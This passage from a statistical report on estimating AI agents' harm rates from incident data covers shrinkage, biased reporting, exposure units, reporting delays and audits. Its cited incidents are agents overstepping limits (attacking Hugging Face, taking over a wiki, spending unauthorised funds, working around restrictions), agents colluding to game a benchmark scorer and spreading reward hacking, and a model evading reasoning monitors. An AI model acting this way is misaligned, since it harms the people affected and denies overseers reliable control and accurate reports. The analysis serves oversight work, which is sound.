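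The standard remedy is to estimate an effect for each base model and a smaller one for each agent. Each agent's estimate then borrows mostly from agents on the same base model, and only a little from the rest. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses this nested structure to estimate how well one AI system performs on different types of task. In one example, 34 task types belong to five benchmarks, and the estimate for each type borrows from others in its benchmark and from the whole set. A developer could use the same statistical model, replacing task types with agents and benchmarks with base models.

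Agents that work together can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% also cheated again on a new problem where they couldn't see anyone else's work, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

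Something similar happened outside an experiment. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive a benchmark's scoring program, and agents taking part in the benchmark attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Counting these agents as 1,200 separate members of a reference class would greatly overstate the evidence, because for estimating how much agents differ, they are closer to a single member.

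### Small systems and large ones

Shrinkage moves the estimates for systems with little exposure furthest towards the class average. This is a mistake if those systems tend to have unusual rates, because the amount of exposure is then evidence about the rate.

Health researchers argued about this problem in the case of Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. Medicare's statistical model kept the estimates for hospitals with few patients close to the national average. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume-Outcome Relationship*, Silber and colleagues (2010) studied 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that small hospitals, taken together, had higher death rates than the model estimated. Few of these hospitals had enough patients for the difference to show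 individually, so the model's estimates had treated their poor results largely as chance.

Silber and colleagues added patient volume to the model, and its predictions improved. A committee of statisticians that reviewed the method for Medicare also wrote, in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (2012), that a shrinkage model can include volume. The model then pulls each small hospital's estimate towards the average for small hospitals. The drawback is that an excellent small hospital gets a worse estimate because other small hospitals are poor.

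For AI agents, the effect could be larger. Suppose the class had 400 incidents in 100 million tasks. A few large agents had 270 incidents in 90 million tasks, or 3 per million, and many small agents had 130 in 10 million, or 13 per million. A new agent has completed 100,000 tasks without an incident. With the Gamma(4, 4) prior, its estimated rate is 3.6 per million using the overall rate of 4 per million, and 9.8 per million using the small agents' rate.

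Part of such a difference may not be real, because operators tend to withdraw agents after incidents. If they withdrew every agent after its first incident, the unlucky agents would have short records and high raw rates even if all agents were equally safe. A developer can avoid this error by grouping agents by something fixed before any incidents, such as the number of customers at launch, instead of by total tasks.

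### Systems recorded only because they failed

Public records of AI failures usually omit the systems that did not fail. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving, all from users' public posts, so it leaves out agents that gave nobody a reason to complain.

This selection can greatly inflate a reference rate. Suppose 100 agents each complete 100,000 tasks, and all have a true harm rate of 4 per million tasks.

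1. Each agent has an expected count of 0.4, so the probability that it has no incidents is e^(−0.4), or 67%.
2. About 33 agents therefore have at least one incident, and together they have about 40.
3. A database that lists only those agents shows 40 incidents in 3.3 million tasks, or 12 per million.

With this reference rate, the hypothetical agent's estimate rises from 2.3 to 3.0 per million. The error is largest when the members of the class have completed few tasks. If each of the 100 agents had completed 2 million tasks, almost all of them would have had an incident, and the database would be nearly complete.

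If the analyst knows the exposure of every listed agent, she can correct for the missing ones by using the probability of n incidents given that there was at least one:

P(n | n ≥ 1) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / [n! (1 − e^(−μ))]

This distribution has a mean of μ/(1 − e^(−μ)). The listed agents averaged 1.21 incidents each, and solving for μ gives 0.4, the correct value. But the correction assumes that the list includes every agent with an incident. People are more likely to report dramatic failures or failures of popular products, and the formula does not account for either.

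Kawano and colleagues show that collecting more data does not remove this kind of bias. They used chatbot conversations in which people had rated every reply, so the true average rating was known. They drew samples in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. Larger samples were just as biased, and their 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. No one could have detected the bias from the sampled ratings alone.

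They recommend sampling at random with known probabilities. An analyst building a reference class this way would pick agents at random from all those deployed over some period and search each one's full record, whether or not anyone had complained about it. The pool would need to include agents no longer in use, since operators have probably withdrawn many of the worst ones.

### Exchangeability among similar agents

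Conditional exchangeability is a more general way of dealing with differences that an analyst can measure. The agents do not need to be exchangeable as they stand. It is enough that, among agents with the same traits, nothing marks one as likelier than another to have a high rate. For agent i, the model is

log λᵢ = β₀ + β·xᵢ + αᵢ

Here xᵢ lists the agent's traits, such as its permissions and its number of customers at launch, β measures their effects, and αᵢ is whatever the traits do not explain. Only the αᵢ have to be exchangeable. Each agent's estimated rate then shrinks towards the rate predicted for agents with similar traits, so we no longer have to choose a single reference class.

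*From Partial Exchangeability to Predictive Probability* (Diniz, 2025) traces partial exchangeability to an example Bruno de Finetti gave in 1938. Two coins look alike but may not be identical. Tosses of the same coin are exchangeable with each other, but not necessarily with tosses of the other coin. For agents, each combination of traits is like a separate coin.

This works less well for traits that vary continuously, such as average task length, because no two agents have exactly the same value. Diniz points out that de Finetti's condition does not require agents with similar values to have similar rates. A newer condition, local exchangeability, adds that requirement by limiting how much the probabilities can change when two cases with similar traits are swapped. A Gaussian process over task length makes a comparable assumption.

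The cost of adding traits is that the class needs more members. Suppose that k agents have known rates and that τ is the standard deviation of the α's. If an analyst estimates the effects of p traits by ordinary regression, and the traits are normally distributed, the variance of the prediction error for a new agent's log-rate is on average

τ² × (1 + 1/k) × (k − 2)/(k − p − 2)

In the next table, the agents' log-rates have a standard deviation of 1.4. If the analyst knew the effects of six traits exactly, those traits would explain three quarters of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of 0.7.

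| Members | Standard deviation of the error, no traits | With six traits | Worth in incidents, with six traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 2.0 |

With ten agents, accounting for six useful traits is no better than ignoring them. With 20 agents, as in Gray Swan's table, the class provides as much information as a little over one incident. Results would be worse in practice, because the agents' own harm rates would be uncertain and some agents would share a base model. Priors on the traits' effects reduce the number of agents needed, but when the class is small they also determine much of the estimate.

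Adding members to the reference class does not remove differences caused by traits nobody has measured. In Alzheimer's research, Huang and colleagues compared two groups of patients with mild cognitive impairment, recruited at different times, to predict who would develop dementia within two years. Models fitted to the earlier group ranked the later patients well by risk but overestimated the risk overall. This is outcome drift, which matching patients on their recorded characteristics does not correct. A table of reference rates could fail in the same way, ranking types of task correctly while overstating the harm rate for all of them. A constant deflator corrects this error if the agent has enough incidents to estimate the deflator.

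## Whether incident counts and exposure are comparable

A deflator absorbs any constant difference between an agent and its class, including a difference in the share of their harms that gets recorded. A harm becomes an incident only when somebody notices it, traces it to the AI system and records it. If one developer searches its logs for failures and its competitors do not, its agent's deflator will rise as though the agent were more dangerous.

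### What the deflator really estimates

Suppose that a system causes λ harms per unit of exposure and that people record a fraction p of them. If each harm has the same chance of entering the record, independently of the others, the incident count is still Poisson, but its mean is pλT instead of λT. If the class has a true rate of λ₀ and a recorded fraction of q, its apparent rate is qλ₀, and the system's expected count is qλ₀T. The estimated ratio therefore tends towards

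pλT / (qλ₀T) = (λ/λ₀) × (p/q)

Exposure cancels but p/q does not, so the model estimates θ + log(p/q) instead of θ, the log of the true ratio. The probability of every possible count depends only on that sum. For example, a true ratio of 1 with p/q = 9 fits any record exactly as well as a true ratio of 9 with p/q = 1, so we can't tell them apart from counts alone.

For example, suppose an open developer's agent and the agents in a reference class from secretive developers each cause 40 harms per million tasks. The open developer records 90% of its agent's harms, and the secretive developers record 10% of theirs. Over 2 million tasks, the open developer's agent causes 80 harms, of which 72 are recorded as incidents. The class's recorded rate is 4 per million, so the expected count is 8, and the agent appears nine times as harmful as the class even though their true rates are equal. The Gamma(4,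 4) prior reduces the ratio only to 76/12, or 6.3. With ten times the exposure, the estimate rises to 724/84, or 8.6. Shrinkage reduces error from chance, but this error comes from unequal recording, so more data moves the estimate closer to the false ratio of nine.

If p and q are both 10%, the ratio is correct, but multiplying it by the class's recorded rate gives a harm rate ten times too low. The rule of three also needs adjusting for unrecorded incidents. After no recorded incidents in T units of exposure, the upper limit is 3/(pT). For 2 million tasks, that limit is 1.5 per million if p = 1 and 15 per million if p = 0.1.

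The fraction of incidents that gets recorded varies widely between fields, by a factor of about 19 in the following two examples. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a consumer body or the government.

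AI companies may differ by as much in what they report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference could easily reflect what the companies publish rather than how their models behave. The compilers warn that they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

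### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report harms, how much they use AI systems, and how often use leads to harm. In their framework, the analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence.

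| Tier | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstain |

The analyst abstains if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Public incident databases usually give only a lower bound on total harm.

One of their questions is in how many conversations a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries represented 2 harms, and the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025.

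Six of the 12 entries were about individual people and three described safety tests. Nearly all of the total came from two broader reports, one of which covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users belong in the exposure figure, because the statement does not show that a chatbot answered them badly. An analyst who did not read the entries could put a count of 12, 10,014 or 110,025 into a Poisson model.

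Mengesha and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from usage data. They estimated that 2.4 million of about 4 million relevant conversations went badly in 2024, and 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. They call this trend "mitigating" and give it a probability of 59% after allowing for uncertainty.

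The two estimates are less separate than intended in the framework, because the harm figures are the exposure figures multiplied by the share of undesired replies that OpenAI reported for its own models. The fall in the rate therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI made those measurements on "challenging" conversations, so if its models give undesired replies less often in ordinary ones, both harm totals are too high.

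Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are safer than absolute figures because a stable reporting bias cancels out. But judging by the usage-based estimates in their own example, the database captured fewer than one harm in a million in 2024 and between 0.25% and 2.8% of harms in 2025, so p apparently rose at least 3,000-fold in a year. A deflator fitted to the database by year would show harm rising drastically while the estimated harm per conversation was falling.

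They decline to answer three of the five questions they work through: those on cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the cyberattacks, exposure is the number of attempts, and nobody outside the firms knows how many fail.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

Even when exposure data exist, the analyst has to decide what counts as one unit of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three candidates for AI in hospitals: each model output, each clinician decision made in response to an output, and each patient encounter in which the AI is active. Suppose an encounter involves 100 outputs and 5 decisions, and one encounter in 10,000 leads to harm. The harm rate is then 100 per million encounters, 20 per million decisions or 1 per million outputs.

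A mismatch in units affects the deflator in the same way as p/q. If an agent takes 40 steps per task and its class takes 10, an agent with the same harm rate per task has a quarter of the class's rate per step. Santoro regards road vehicles as the one field where this problem largely disappears, because regulators can observe both crashes and miles, although analysts still had to interpolate some of Waymo's mileage.

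### Correcting for misfiled reports

Sorting reports into types of harm introduces further errors. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, fitted a model that corrects for such errors. They used it to compare an expert ranking of security risks from the software-security organisation OWASP with 6,639 public reports about AI systems. Three language models assigned each report to one of 20 categories or to none.

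The correction uses two measures of the classifier's accuracy. Precision is the share of the reports filed under a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the reports belonging there that the classifier files correctly. If the classifier files m reports under a category, the corrected number is roughly

m × precision / recall

With 100 reports, a precision of 13% and a recall of 50%, this gives 26. Lambros and Wilson treat the filed counts as negative binomial and give precision and recall their own probability distributions, so uncertainty about the classifier widens the final intervals. Measured precision ranged from 13% to 93%. (They write that low precision produces a large upward correction, but by itself it should lower the estimate. Only low recall raises it.)

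Much of the correction depends on assumed values for recall. Of the 6,639 reports, 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a database of wider AI harms. For the wider harms, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall in 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed a Beta(1, 101) prior with a mean of about 1%. The central 95% of that prior runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, so correcting a count for recall could mean multiplying it by anything from 28 to 4,000. The counts cannot narrow this range, for the same reason that they cannot be used to estimate p.

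The accuracy checks are also fragile. One of the two authors labelled all 1,200 reports in the reference set and overruled the language models on 553 of them. For most categories, the interval for their rank spans ten or more places. Even with perfect measurements, the model would correct only for the misfiling of reports in a database. Because it does not correct for unreported harms and has no exposure data, its results are not harm rates.

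### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its list had 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The list does not include the total number of agent runs, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. They also cannot compare the list with earlier years, when OpenAI had a different rule for what to publish.

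What counts as one incident is also unclear. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In another episode, its agents left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which an analyst could count as one incident or as 17,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers documented the posts and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode.

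Anthropic published one measure of exposure, the number of test runs behind the previous section's rate of 21 incidents per million, but it covers tests rather than customers' use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of the three incidents consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 43 per million. Either count can work, as with other clustered incidents, if the analyst counts the reference class the same way.

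The threshold for counting something as an incident matters as much as the unit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the attacks in its cybersecurity tests. A developer who includes them will have a higher count than one who leaves them out.

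*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, comes closer to giving a rate. Automated monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its completions (its responses) and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. These figures are upper limits on how often the monitor detected misbehaviour, and they do not show how often that misbehaviour caused harm.

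### Delays between event and report

The four incidents that OpenAI added to its list in October all took place in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one case, on 26 June, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September. In July, Anthropic found events that had happened in April, and in August it found another incident from January.

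AI companies often depended on others to discover incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI only later traced it to its own models. Anthropic began its review because of that case, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. One company's disclosure can therefore increase the fraction of incidents recorded at another.

Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. If incidents take three months to surface, the last three months will have none on record, and a deflator that varies by month will fall. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each month's expected count by F(d), the share of incidents that surface within d months, where d is the number of months since then.

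Suppose the hypothetical agent spread its 2 million tasks evenly over a year, and delays are equally likely to take any value up to six months. On average, half of the incidents from the last six months have been discovered, so the year's records are equivalent to nine months of complete records. The expected count falls from 8 to 6. With 3 incidents and the Gamma(4, 4) prior, the estimated rate rises from 2.3 to 2.8 per million. This calculation assumes that the class's own record is complete and that the delays are known. Estimating F from discovered incidents alone underestimates the delays, because the incidents with the longest delays have not yet been discovered.

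### What reporting laws would supply

Mengesha and colleagues compare the main legal duties to report AI incidents. The table adds whether each duty would give an analyst an incident count or an exposure figure.

| Duty | What it covers | Count | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of leading developers | Yes, for the state | No |
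| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | Yes, for the state | No |
| EU AI Act, incident reports on high-risk systems | Serious incidents known to providers and deployers | Yes, for national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents known to providers | Yes, for the EU's AI Office | No |
| EU AI Act, monitoring after release | Data that providers must collect on systems in use | Possibly | Possibly, but the law specifies no method |

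None of these laws requires companies to publish the incident reports, and the EU does not require its authorities to combine them. A regulator could therefore have an incident count that outside analysts lack, but it would still need exposure data from another source. For ordinary harms, such as a deleted customer file, the state laws would provide neither incident counts nor exposure data. The EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms, and its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

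The deadlines would shorten only the delay after a developer learns of an incident. From that point, California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but most of the delay for the OpenAI incidents from June came earlier. Some events may also not clearly fit any category that has a deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki posts fit neither category cleanly.

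A law can also change p, the probability that an incident is reported. Wei and Heim argue that a system meant to help companies learn from failures works poorly if the same reports can lead to fines, because people then have a reason not to report. But an enforced duty to report may lead companies to disclose incidents they would once have kept private. An analyst who compares an agent's record under a new law with a class record from before the law would mistake either change in reporting for a difference in safety.

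### Audited logs

The most direct remedy is to measure p, the share of harms that are recorded. An auditor searches a random sample of an agent's tasks for harms and checks how many were already on record. If 5 of 20 harms were on record, p is about 25%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 49%. For the hypothetical agent, a p of 25% would imply about 6 harms per million tasks, so finding 20 would require examining over 3 million tasks, more than the agent has ever performed. The auditor would therefore have to measure p on minor failures and assume it is the same for serious ones, even though people probably notice serious failures more often.

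An audit also depends on complete logs and a search that can detect harm. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents. In its own search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic used an initial filter to choose 9.2 million for Claude to review, so Claude could not find any incident the filter had missed.

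Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the incident involving its model Mythos 5 because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. An agent that explains its actions persuasively may therefore have a lower p. If one auditor applied the same search to an agent and its class, p and q would probably be closer and the ratio more reliable, but differences due to persuasive explanations would remain.

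### Capture-recapture

When two groups record harms separately, the overlap between their lists contains information about the harms neither found. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 12 harms and customers report 10, with 4 on both lists.

1. The developer found 4 of the customers' 10 harms, so its monitoring appears to catch 40% of all harms.
2. If its 12 harms are 40% of the total, the total is 12/0.4, or 30.
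3. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different harms, so their combined p is 60%.

This works only if the lists are independent and every harm has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Suppose there are 60 harms, 20 easy to notice and 40 hard to notice, and each list includes 60% of the first group and 5% of the second. On average, each list then has 14 harms and the two lists share 7.3, so the estimated total is 14 × 14/7.3, or about 27, which is less than half the true total.

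Aviation data show how hard it is to check these assumptions. Wei and Heim report that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the wildlife-strike reports in the US database and duplicated another 7%. From those shares, the formula would estimate overall reporting at about 54%, far below the published 91%. The gap may arise because the sources are not independent or because the figures cover different flights. For an agent with three incidents, the overlap would usually be too small to use. In the Anthropic cases, the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so there was no overlap and the formula gives no finite total.

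### Bounds on p/q

An analyst who cannot measure p and q may still be able to limit them. If R is the estimated ratio, the true ratio lies between

R × (lowest q)/(highest p) and R × (highest q)/(lowest p)

For the open developer, R was 9. If an audit shows that p is between 0.8 and 1, and q could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, the true ratio lies between 0.45 and 5.6, so the agent could be anywhere from less than half to more than five times as harmful as its class. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying methods of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, to incident databases. The bounds assume only that the ranges for p and q contain the true values, but they ignore sampling error unless the analyst also replaces R with an interval.

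The same formula shows how much under-reporting would overturn a conclusion. The hypothetical agent's ratio was 0.375, so if p/q is below 0.375 (for example, if p is 20% and q is 60%), the agent is worse than its class despite its better record.

A developer willing to assume more can give log(p/q) a prior distribution. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty about a quantity as a factor, where a factor of two means a 95% interval from half the estimate to double it. If p and q are each uncertain by a factor of two and have the same central value, log(p/q) has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as that assumed for the log-deflator. The model then attributes half of any departure from the class to recording. The agent's most probable deflator moves from 0.62 to 0.73, and its rate, measured by the class's standard of recording, moves from 2.5 to 2.9 per million. Even with unlimited incidents,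 the true deflator would be uncertain by a factor of two.
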